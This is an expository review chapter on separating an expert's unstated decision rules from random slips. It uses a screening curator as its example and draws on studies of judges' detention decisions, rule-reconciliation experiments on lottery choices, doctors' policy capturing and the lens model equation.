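The most direct check is to change only the suspected feature. Someone could prepare two versions of a trial abstract, one saying "at one hospital" and the other "at 12 hospitals", and show them to the expert weeks apart among other papers. If the candidate rule is right, she should reject the single-site version and include the other in about 90% of pairs, because she has to avoid a slip on both. If the number of sites makes no difference and she would normally include the trial, slips would produce that result in only about 5% of pairs. Ten pairs should be enough to distinguish a rule from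 slips. Both versions must be believable, though, so a trial with 12,000 patients would be a poor choice, because few hospitals could recruit that many on their own.

Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, used a similar approach on business software, where changing one field can trigger changes elsewhere through hidden rules. An AI agent edited records and looked for changes it had not made. It recovered 14 to 17 of the 20 rules it could observe, depending on the language model and the version of the software. Its errors came from rules it never tested, not from rules it misread. A feature that nobody thinks to vary would escape notice in the same way. A curator's unstated rules should also be harder to find, because the agent could read the rules' definitions and the software applied them without error.

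### Features behind judges' decisions

Sometimes a model predicts an expert's choices from data so detailed that nobody can say which features matter. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examines this problem with judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again.

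Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict judges' detention decisions from mug shots alone. They then ranked defendants who were not in the training data by their predicted chance of detention. The judges jailed defendants in the top quarter 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

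Known influences explained little of the algorithm's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected each defendant's sex, age and race, and ratings of skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also asked people to look at pairs of photos and guess which defendant the judge had jailed. All this information together explained only 22% of the variation in the predictions. People's guesses were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

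Any two real faces differ in dozens of ways, which makes it hard to tell which differences the algorithm was using. So they built a second model that generated realistic mug shots, and used it to alter a face until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. They showed 54 people 50 pairs of these images each, asked which face had the higher prediction, and gave them feedback. After 30 pairs, accuracy reached 67%. When asked what differed, nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well groomed the person was.

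A separate group of 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming. The best-groomed quarter of defendants had a detention rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter. To look for another feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new predictor on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming. This time, people noticed how heavy or wide the face was. The quarter of defendants with the heaviest faces had a detention rate 7 percentage points lower than the quarter with the least heavy faces.

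Both features were new to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. In a laboratory experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered one of these features at random and asked participants to decide as if they were judges. Participants were more likely to jail a defendant who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alteration was random, this is good evidence that the features affected participants' decisions, but Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that the features affect real judges' decisions.

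Because these patterns predict new cases, random slips cannot explain them. But a judge would probably not defend jailing someone for looking scruffy. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the face's influence to error. Risk could explain it only if the photo-based predictions were nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest as they were among released defendants, the only group with rearrest data. The analysis also combined different judges' decisions, so some judges may have followed neither pattern.

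A consistent pattern can pass every check in the last section even if the expert didn't intend it, so she has to see the candidate rule and say whether she stands by it.

### Describing a pattern automatically

Language models can now do some of the naming that Ludwig and Mullainathan left to people. Dell and Rambachan (2026) find in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* that many recent methods follow the same steps: score each item, compare items with high and low scores, name what separates them, and test that description on fresh data. Researchers have mostly used these methods to explain outcomes such as a judge's decision, but the outcome could also be whether the curator departs from her rules.

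One example concerns child protection in Michigan, where investigators decide whether to open a case against a family. Researchers trained a model to predict this decision from the investigators' written notes, then grouped cases with similar risk according to administrative records. Within each group, a language model compared the notes with the highest and lowest predictions. It found five themes, including signs of injury and evidence of adequate care. In cases held back for testing, these themes captured about 84% of what the original model could predict from the notes.

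The same design would suit the curator. A language model could take the papers her rules would include and compare those she is most likely to include with those she is most likely to reject, according to the model derived from her choices. Her rules would include both groups, so they cannot explain why the predictions differ.

Another method starts from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar content. A single direction in the embedding space usually mixes several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to separate them by rewriting each embedding as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers build these features without using the outcome, then select the ones that predict it. The curator could therefore build the features from thousands of abstracts she has never screened and use her 1,000 choices to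 select among them.

Dell and Rambachan applied this method to 2,951 survey answers about the causes of inflation to predict how much inflation each person expected. Ten ordinary variables explained 10.8% of the variation among people held back for testing. Adding 20 features from the autoencoder raised this to 16.7%. When the researchers replaced those features with a language model's descriptions of them, the figure was 14.7%. Putting the features into words lost about a third of the improvement, so a rule stated in words may only approximate the pattern behind it.

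### How to avoid inventing patterns

People find patterns easily, including ones that aren't there. Ludwig and Mullainathan give an illustration. Suppose papers vary on 40 yes-or-no features and only one affects the curator's decision. A paper she included and a paper she rejected will differ on about 20 features, so comparing them yields about 20 possible explanations, nearly all wrong.

More data helps, but the number of possible groupings remains a problem. The 15 rejections among the 250 multi-site trials are probably slips. Suppose 20 of those trials involved children and she rejected four of them, or 20%, compared with 6% of all multi-site trials. If the 15 rejections fell at random, a particular group of 20 papers would contain four or more of them only about 2% of the time. But if someone checked 40 unrelated groups of that size, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious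 is about 60%.

The simplest *correction for many tests* divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of groupings examined. With 40 groupings, a pattern must have less than a 0.125% probability of occurring by chance. The pattern in children's trials fails this test. The single-site pattern would pass even after millions of comparisons, because that group contains 45 of the 60 rejections and a random scatter would put only about ten there. The number of groupings must include every one that someone tried and dropped. Dell and Rambachan mention an automatic procedure that generated 3,296 candidate patterns, of which only 13 survived correction.

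When a program does the searching, *shuffled labels* are another safeguard. Someone reassigns her 60 rejections at random among the 300 papers, runs the whole search again and records the strongest pattern it finds. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how strong a pattern the search tends to find by chance. A real pattern should be stronger than at least 95% of the patterns recorded. Unlike the simple correction, shuffling accounts for features that overlap, such as trial size and number of sites. It doesn't work for a search done by eye, because nobody can search the papers afresh 1,000 times.

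*Held-out papers* protect against both problems. If someone searches for patterns in 700 papers and tests the candidates on the other 300, it doesn't matter how many groupings they tried on the 700. But this leaves fewer papers to search, and the test set may be too small for rare rules. The 300 held-out papers would include about 15 of the 50 single-site trials, which is enough, but only two or three of the papers affected by a rule that applies to eight. If the curator is still screening, new papers are often a better test set.

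Held-out data can also become a less reliable test with repeated use, because each time researchers adjust a model after looking at the test results, they fit it a little more closely to those items. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore kept about 19,000 cases in a "lock-box", untouched until a journal had accepted their paper. Their main findings were similar in those cases. They also kept all arrests of the same person in the same part of the data, so that the algorithm could not do well just by recognising someone. For the same reason, two reports of one trial should never be split between the search set and the test set.

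Even a real pattern tends to look stronger in the data used to choose it. The group with the highest rejection rate often ranks first partly by luck, so its rate is likely to be lower among new papers. The reported rate should come from the test set, preferably for a pattern chosen before anyone looked at that set.

### Looking for a second pattern

Adding the single-site rule would resolve 45 of the curator's 120 disagreements and create five new ones, on the single-site trials she included. That leaves 80 disagreements and raises agreement from 85% to 90%, which is half of the possible improvement, since the ceiling is 95%. Dell and Rambachan call this kind of ratio *completeness*, the improvement from the named patterns divided by the largest improvement available. In the judges' case, grooming, facial heaviness and all the previously known features together explained 27% of the variation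 in the algorithm's predictions, so most of what the algorithm had found was still unidentified.

The curator's remaining departures are mostly inclusions. She included 60 of the 500 papers that her rules exclude, while a 5% slip rate alone would produce 25. If she meant to include *x* of the 500, then 0.95*x* + 0.05(500 − *x*) = 60, so *x* is about 39. Adding the 50 single-site trials gives the 89 intended departures.

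If she includes 30 of the 50 large industry-funded trials, as supposed earlier, the rate of 60% is too high for slips and too low for a rule that covers the whole group. The group may contain two kinds of trial, such as those that published all their data and those that did not, or she may be undecided about industry funding. A retest can distinguish these explanations, as it can for the papers her rules don't cover. She should change about 10% of her answers if there are two kinds of trial, and about 48% if she is undecided and judges each trial afresh.

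If the group contains two kinds, she meant to include about 31 of the 50, which leaves about eight of the 39 unexplained. Those eight may follow a narrower rule, but 1,000 choices are probably too few to find it.

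## What does the expert decide when shown the conflict?

The curator rejected 45 of the 50 single-site trials that her rules would include. Even if a retest shows that she does this consistently, she might decide the habit was a mistake once she noticed it. *Reconciliation* tests this by showing her a paper, the verdict she gave and the verdict her rule implies, then letting her change her choice, her rule, both or neither.

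### What each answer suggests

| She changes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Her choice | The choice was a slip |
| Her rule | The rule describes her intent badly |
| Both | The rule needs rewording, and the choice was wrong under the new wording too |
| Neither | An unstated exception, confusion or indifference |

The true-and-error model infers slips from repeated answers, whereas reconciliation relies on the expert's own opinion of her choice. Reconciliation is therefore reliable only if she answers freely. She may change a choice because she thinks the screen is prompting her to, and the original choice would then be wrongly recorded as a slip.

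The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. If she changes neither, it helps to ask whether she would give the same verdict on a similar paper. If she says yes and gives a reason, she is probably making an exception. If she says that either verdict would do, there may be nothing to correct.

### An experiment with six rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this procedure on 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, the subjects saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, which were shown as coloured circles and could pay up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied for them or to make the choice themselves.

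Six of the rules were standard principles of decision theory, such as transitivity. Six were *control rules*, each the reverse of a standard one. For example, transitivity gives A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C, while its control rule gives them C. The other six were meaningless fillers that made the reversals harder to notice.

Subjects were paid based on one of their decisions, chosen by dice at the end. If that decision was whether to adopt a rule, the rule determined their lottery if they had adopted it, and otherwise they chose the lottery themselves. Someone who wanted to follow a rule only some of the time therefore had a reason to turn it down. Subjects adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10%.

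In the second stage, the participants made 33 choices between lotteries that had tempted people to break the standard rules in earlier studies. Adopting a rule did not help them follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had turned it down broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The curator may likewise be sincere about her rules and still break them often.

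In the third stage, reconciliation, subjects saw each rule they had adopted and broken beside the choices that broke it, with a note that the rule called for different ones. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither. The table shows what they did. The rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few subjects did both or made new choices that still broke the rule.

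| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is best of A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
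| Branch independence: replacing a part that A and B share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: if A beats B once, choose A over B every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When subjects resolved a conflict one way or the other, they sided with the standard rule nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking these rules is often a mistake by the subject's own standards, though they warn against generalising. The overall 47% depends heavily on dominance, which accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. If each rule counted equally, the figure would be 57%.

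Subjects left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect fatigue, because the share rose from 31% at a subject's first opportunity to resolve a conflict with a given rule to 40% at the last. That rise could be chance, but in another version of the experiment, which gave subjects more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that people can reasonably keep a rule in general and set it aside in a particular case. For example, a curator who rejects one large trial because she distrusts its statistics may see no need to rewrite her rule about sample size.

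### Did subjects change their choices to please?

The control rules show roughly how willing people are to go along with any rule on the screen. When subjects had adopted a control rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. If they were equally willing to go along with the standard rules, that could account for 20 of the 47 percentage points.

That subtraction is rough, because people who adopt an absurd rule may be less careful than the rest. But the gap was similar among subjects who had adopted both a rule and its reverse, who changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the standard rule and 19% with the control rule. A difference between careful and careless people therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

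The gap disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the exercise online with 500 people and only the independence rule. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, whether they had broken independence or its reverse, the control rule. Without the control, that 31% would have looked like evidence that people wanted to follow independence.

The online study also gives reason to doubt that a changed choice was always a slip. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who gave up the rule. One participant said that the conflicts had come up on the hardest choices, and that it had seemed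 best to switch them all to what the rule would pick. This participant was using the rule to settle choices that could have gone either way. If the curator does the same with papers she is torn about, her changes will look like corrected slips.

### A reanalysis and a replication

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. The original test had treated every conflict as independent evidence, although many came from the same person, and had given more weight to rules with more lottery questions. After correcting both problems, they found that subjects changed their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its control in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

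The other four rules did not all fail for the same reason. For independence, the rates were 34% and 24%, and the much larger online study found no difference either. For consistency, subjects changed their choices in 79% of conflicts, the highest rate for any rule, but so few people had adopted its control rule that there were only seven conflicts for comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the result is better read as missing evidence than as evidence that people meant to contradict themselves.

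They then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They chose this rule because it had done well in the reanalysis, and they registered their plan in advance. On average, participants who had adopted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but both figures are far below the 71% and 17% that the same calculation gives for the original laboratory subjects.

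The adoption rates may help explain the drop. In the new experiment, 78% of participants adopted the rule and 51% adopted its reverse, compared with 12% who adopted the reverse in the laboratory. When half the participants accept a rule to take the option they just passed over, many of them probably haven't understood it. If so, their later decision to keep or drop it is weak evidence of what they want.

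Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. Dominance, independence and branch independence, which all involve mixtures of lotteries, had the highest shares of unresolved conflicts. But Bayle and colleagues also argue that people who break independence are better understood as rejecting it. The two explanations call for treating the choice differently, but a subject who leaves everything unchanged fits both.

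### When most violations looked intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got nearly the opposite result. They dropped the control rules, in case these absurd rules had made the standard ones look more attractive. They called each rule a "choice assistant". They also let subjects revisit every choice a rule applied to, including choices that already followed it, and showed all the choices for one rule together.

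Their lotteries gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, a random draw determined the prizes as follows.

| Chance of this outcome | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is the better choice by dominance. Anyone who takes it, however, has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that the other lottery would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might prefer the second lottery even after hearing about dominance.

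The main analysis covered 237 people at the University of Bonn and four rules, giving 948 combinations of person and rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. In 59% of the combinations, the person never broke the rule, and another 16% had no clear interpretation. In the remaining 240, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

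Intentional violations made up 45% of the clear cases for the dominance rule and 91% for branch independence. About 55% of the subjects were hard to classify as individuals, because they either did something ambiguous on at least one rule or made a mistake on one rule and intentionally violated another.

### Why the results differ

By the same measure, only 22% of the conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects clearly resolved were intentional (13 out of 60), compared with 70% in Herweg and colleagues' Bonn study. Much of the gap arises because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered reconciliation only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, while Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the rule. These people made up about 70% of the intentional cases in Bonn.

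When Herweg and colleagues recalculated their results for adopters only, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. It dropped from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 91% to 63% for branch independence, and from about 75% to about 45% for transitivity and consistency.

If researchers leave out everyone who rejected a rule at the start, they lose the people most likely to break it on purpose. If they include these people, they may count inaction as deliberate. A subject who rejected a rule, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without thinking would be classed as an intentional violator, while an equally bored subject who had adopted the rule would be classed as unclear. Subjects in Bonn left their decision about the rule unchanged in 90% of cases. Herweg and colleagues point out that inertia cannot explain all the intentional cases, because subjects gave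 up an adopted rule in 29% of them, but it could still explain some of the rest.

The layout of the lotteries seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues showed the same problems to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which hides how the prizes of the two lotteries line up. Nobody broke dominance in this format, because the better lottery was obvious. For the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional.

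The two studies also used different rules. Herweg and colleagues left out the rule about irrelevant alternatives, which had produced some of the strongest evidence of mistakes. Their "consistency" rule requires people to treat two lotteries alike if both offer the same prizes with the same chances, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's requires only that people repeat their own choice. People may break the first rule because they dislike regret, but breaking the second is hard to defend unless the person has no real preference.

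No experiment has varied the remaining differences one at a time. Average adoption was 61% in Bonn and 85% in Ohio, which fits the suspicion that control rules make the standard ones look better. But the Bonn subjects also read more exact descriptions of the rules, which may have discouraged some of them from adopting the rules.

Arguments for and against a rule can also affect the decision. Herweg and colleagues describe two studies in which Humphrey and Kruse showed people an argument against what they had just chosen, then let them choose again. Many people who had broken a rule broke it again. They had not adopted the rule beforehand, so they had no earlier commitment to honour. The curator has written her rules down and may feel some pressure to follow them, whatever she thinks of the paper in front of her.

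### Asking about choices that don't conflict

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, measured how often people change an answer simply because someone invites them to. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments and presented the same choice in several ways. They then put two of a student's answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students could keep both answers, change one or change both, and never had to endorse a general rule.

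About half of the pairs were placebos, in which the two answers already agreed. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the revision rate was 46.0% for conflicting pairs and 1.9% for placebos, so the invitation to revise had little effect by itself. But students who saw two different answers side by side may have guessed that the researcher wanted them to match, and the placebos don't control for that.

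Over the two sessions, the students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, but for one principle they did not fall at all. This principle says that people should choose the same way whether or not they can see what else might have happened earlier, and the students kept choosing differently when they could see it. This suggests that pressure to be consistent did not drive all the changes, since it should have reduced inconsistencies with this principle too.

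### Judging one's own reasons

Showing experts a rule puts some pressure on them to agree with it. In the VariErr study, Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this pressure by asking annotators whether their own earlier explanations still made sense. The explanations appeared without names, mixed with those of the other annotators.

In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that it did, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected this. Another called the two statements contradictory because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and also had second thoughts, although two colleagues found the explanation convincing. Two others answered that the text gives a lowest price but no highest one, and both stood by their answer.

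Under the study's definition, the first two labels are errors and the third is not. When annotators give different labels and each still accepts their own explanation, the difference counts as real variation. The 500 items had received a total of 878 different labels, about 1.8 per item. The researchers removed 129 labels that the annotators who had given them no longer supported, which left 1.5 per item. Krippendorff's alpha, adapted to items with several labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

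Asking the author is a different test from asking colleagues. Colleagues sometimes rejected explanations that the author still accepted, especially for the label "neither". When the goal is to capture one expert's own judgement, such a rejection shows only that other people disagree with her.

A written reason can also show whether a disagreement comes from a slip or an unstated rule. If the curator noted "only 60 participants" on a trial that had 600, she misread the abstract. If she noted "one hospital", she was probably following a rule. She should write the reason when she makes the choice, because a reason written later may be a justification she has only just thought of. The annotators needed about three minutes to label and explain each item, and about two more to judge the explanations, so she might write reasons for only a sample of papers.

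### A procedure for the curator

Reconciliation should wait until the blind retest is over. The retest implies that about 36 of her 120 departures are slips, so if she is perfectly frank, reconciliation should produce about 36 changes.

Suppose she changes 57. She may have given in to the rule on 21 departures she meant, a quarter of the 84. Or seeing the rule may have helped her notice mistakes she makes every time, which a blind retest cannot reveal. Those 21 changes need checking before anyone counts them as slips.

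The message to the expert should state both verdicts and leave the judgement to her: "You excluded this paper. Rule 1 would include it. Would you change your verdict, the rule, both or neither?" Telling her that she has broken rule 1 would imply that her verdict is wrong and the rule is right.

None of the four answers should be the default, and all should take about the same effort. Subjects in the Ohio laboratory could leave a conflict unresolved by doing nothing, so for the online study Nielsen and Rehbeck required one answer about the rule and another about the choices. The curator can reverse a verdict with one click but has to find words for a new rule. A button marked "this rule needs changing" would let her write the new wording later.

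About half the papers she sees should have no conflict. She probably slipped on only four or five of the 680 papers where she and the rules agree, so in a sample of 40 she should change her answer on none or perhaps one. If she changes six, the question is making her doubt her answers.

The expert should judge conflicts one at a time before seeing them in groups, because a group suggests an explanation. She might decide that rejecting one single-site trial was too harsh and reverse it, but seeing ten such rejections together might lead her to recognise a policy. Herweg and colleagues grouped choices for this reason, so that people's own behaviour could serve as an argument for or against a rule.

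Control rules need some adaptation, since an expert has no reason to have adopted the reverse of her own rules. They are most useful when someone proposes a new rule to her. For example, "exclude trials that took place at a single site" could be mixed with decoys, rules that her choices do not support, such as "exclude trials that took place at more than ten sites" or "exclude trials with more than eight authors". If she accepts several decoys, her acceptance of the single-site rule means little. With only ten decoys, she could reject them all and still have a true rate of accepting such rules as high as 26%.

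Sessions should be short. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects showed possible signs of fatigue after facing six conflicts on average, so 120 in one sitting would be too many. A random sample of 40 departures and 40 agreements would fit into four sessions of 20 papers. The order should be mixed so that the answers she gives when tired don't all concern the same rule.

Finally, she should rejudge the papers whose verdicts she changed, at least two weeks later and without seeing the rule or her earlier answers. If all 57 changes had corrected slips, we would expect her to repeat the new verdict on about 54 papers. If she had merely deferred to the rule on 21 of them, we would expect her to repeat it on only about 35 and return to her original verdict on the rest. A new rule needs a similar test on fresh papers. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not retest their subjects later, and Herweg and colleagues let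 each subject revise a decision only once, so neither study shows whether the revised answers would have lasted.

### Rules from an experimenter and rules from an expert

The subjects in these experiments judged rules that researchers had offered them a few minutes earlier, whereas the curator wrote her own rules after years of screening papers. She might therefore defend them more stubbornly and reverse good choices to protect them, or she might see them as a rough summary and amend them without hesitation. None of these experiments tests which is more likely.

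She endorsed all her rules from the start, so she is more like the people who adopted a rule than those who rejected it. The lower shares of intentional violations among adopters in Bonn are a closer comparison for her than the overall 70%. But those shares ranged from 13% to 63% depending on the rule, too wide a range to predict what she would do.

Transitivity applies to every set of three lotteries, so a person who makes one exception has broken it. "Exclude industry-funded work" is a rule of thumb, and the curator may have expected exceptions when she wrote it. She also knows things about clinical trials that the rule leaves out, whereas the students had all the information about each lottery. Both differences should make her more likely than the students to amend a rule. The researchers chose lotteries that would provoke violations, so the proportions they found do not estimate what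 share of an expert's ordinary departures from a rule are slips.

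## What have studies of working experts found?

Researchers have often compared what working experts, such as doctors and stockbrokers, say they do with a model of what they did. Few of these studies report how the experts judged the same case a second time, so most can measure the gap between the experts' account and the model but can't show how much of it comes from inconsistency and how much from unstated rules.

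### How researchers capture a policy

In *policy capturing*, also called judgement analysis, an expert judges many cases that all supply the same kinds of information, called *cues*. A researcher then fits a model that predicts the judgements from the cues, usually by giving each cue a weight and adding up the results:

predicted judgement = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>*x*<sub>*k*</sub>.

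Here *x*₁ is the value of the first cue and *b*₁ is its weight. If all the cues are on a common scale, a weight near zero means the cue made little difference. The weights describe the expert's captured policy, a simple kind of choice-derived model.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues applied this method to 35 family doctors near Plymouth. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and marked, from 0% to 100%, how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The 13 cues included cholesterol level, age and smoking. The researchers generated them so that no two were closely related, which made it easier to tell which ones a doctor was using. Afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced them and in which direction.

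The table shows how many doctors said a cue made them more likely to prescribe, and how many made judgements that showed a statistically significant effect in that direction.

| Cue | Said it counted in favour (of 34) | Significant effect (of 33) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
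| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |

Almost all the doctors said that family history counted, but it detectably affected the ratings of only seven. Part of this mismatch is due to the test. If the model accounted for half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight had to reach about 0.13 to be significant with 130 patients, so the test would miss many small but real effects. The mismatch also appears in the average weights, which don't depend on that threshold. Family history had about a sixth of the weight of cholesterol, while the doctors' median ratings of their importance were 7 and 9 out of 10.

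Doctors who said they ignored a cue usually did ignore it, but those who said they used a cue might or might not have done so. Most of the mismatch between what doctors said and did therefore came from stated rules that they did not follow. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risks mattered but could not weigh so many at once. A doctor who overlooked family history in every patient would look consistent on a retest, but might want to correct the omission after noticing it.

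Smoking was different, because many doctors openly rejected the obvious medical rule, which is to treat smokers sooner because smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to treat a smoker, and 11 had a significant weight in that direction. Some thought the drug would be wasted on someone who kept smoking, and others would withhold it until the patient changed. Anyone comparing these doctors with a guideline based only on risk could easily mistake a deliberate policy for carelessness.

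Evans and colleagues found that the doctors agreed poorly with one another. That comparison cannot show how often any one doctor would have changed an answer.

### Do doctors recognise their own policies?

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes a more direct test, in which 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. The doctors were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their judgements.

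In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before judging each patient. Their ratings of how important each kind of information was corresponded more closely to what they had looked at than to what had affected their judgements. So doctors may know what they look at without knowing what affects their judgements. If the curator is similar, "I check who paid for the trial" could accurately describe how she reads a paper but be little help in predicting whether she includes it.

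In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Harries found that doctors used, on average, about four of the 12 or 13 available cues. Her results led her to reject two explanations for the mismatch between the policies doctors stated and those captured from their decisions. One was that doctors knew their own policies but could not state them, and the other was that the linear model had created a false mismatch. She also found that doctors' stated policies were more alike than their captured ones, which makes sense if doctors were partly describing an ideal way to prescribe.

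### What a simple model leaves out

The *lens model equation* shows where the unexplained part of a judgement could come from. It applies when someone uses cues to estimate an outcome, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. The researcher fits one linear model to the judgements and another to the outcomes, using the same cues. The equation is

*r*<sub>a</sub> = *G* *R*<sub>e</sub> *R*<sub>s</sub> + *C* √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²),

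where

- *r*<sub>a</sub> is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes;
- *R*<sub>s</sub> is the correlation between the judgements and the model's predictions of them;
- *R*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the outcomes and the model's predictions of them;
- *G* is the correlation between the two models' predictions;
- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders, the parts that the models fail to predict.

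The equation works because fitting a linear model in the usual way leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The predicted part of the judgement can therefore correlate only with the predicted part of the outcome, and the judgement's remainder only with the outcome's remainder.

*R*<sub>s</sub> can be low because the expert applies a policy erratically or because the expert applies a steady policy that the linear model cannot represent. Researchers sometimes treat *R*<sub>s</sub> as a measure of consistency, which overlooks the second possibility. *C* helps to distinguish these two cases. Random slips do not predict outcomes, so if *C* is clearly above zero, the expert is using something that the model lacks. A value near zero is harder to interpret, since a steady habit may have nothing to do with the outcome.

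A linear model can miss part of how stockbrokers judge stocks. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), Slovic asked two brokers to rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. How each broker interpreted one factor often depended on the value of another. A model that only adds up separate effects would leave these combinations unexplained, and they would look like inconsistency. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman also illustrated how to describe investors' use of information numerically. They warned that limits in their sample and cases made the experiment a demonstration of the method rather than a finished study.

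The curator's reading list has no outside outcome to predict, but her second judgement of each paper can take its place in the equation. *C* then shows how much of the remainder comes back. Suppose that an inclusion counts as 1 and an exclusion as 0, and that the rules' verdict is the only cue. Her choices correlate with that verdict at 0.68 on each pass. If she includes the same share of papers both times, her 9.5% rate of changed answers means that the two passes correlate at 0.797. The two fitted models make the same predictions, so *G* is 1 and

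0.797 = 0.68² + *C*(1 − 0.68²).

This gives a *C* of about 0.62. Her stated rules account for 46% of the variation in her choices, something repeatable outside those rules for another third, and inconsistency for the remaining fifth. Without the second pass, we would know only that the rules leave 54% unexplained.

### Rheumatologists who judged the same patients twice

Kirwan and his collaborators studied how rheumatologists assess arthritis, often using "paper patients", written descriptions of real cases. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* reports a correlation of 0.90 between assessments made on paper and assessments of the same patients in person. Paper patients therefore seem a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least in this disease.

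Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983) modelled two rheumatologists' judgements of how active the disease was in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II*. Three clinical variables explained more than 94% of the variation, but the models differed markedly from the doctors' own accounts of what they did. Slips cannot explain much of that mismatch, because the models left less than 6% of the variation unexplained. The two doctors were applying steady policies that they described inaccurately. However, signs of arthritis often rise and fall together, so the three variables in a model may not be the ones the doctor had in mind.

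Results were less uniform when doctors judged whether a patient had improved. In *Measuring physicians' judgment*, Kirwan, Currey and Brooks (1985) gave 34 Australian rheumatologists written data on 50 treated patients. The models explained from 45% to 94% of the variation, depending on the doctor. The doctors often disagreed with one another, partly because they were inconsistent and partly because they used the data differently. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. III*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues also found serious disagreements among 48 British rheumatologists.

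A poor fit alone is not enough to identify its cause. For the doctor whose model explained 45% of the variation, the other 55% might have come from inconsistency, a policy that the model could not represent, or both.

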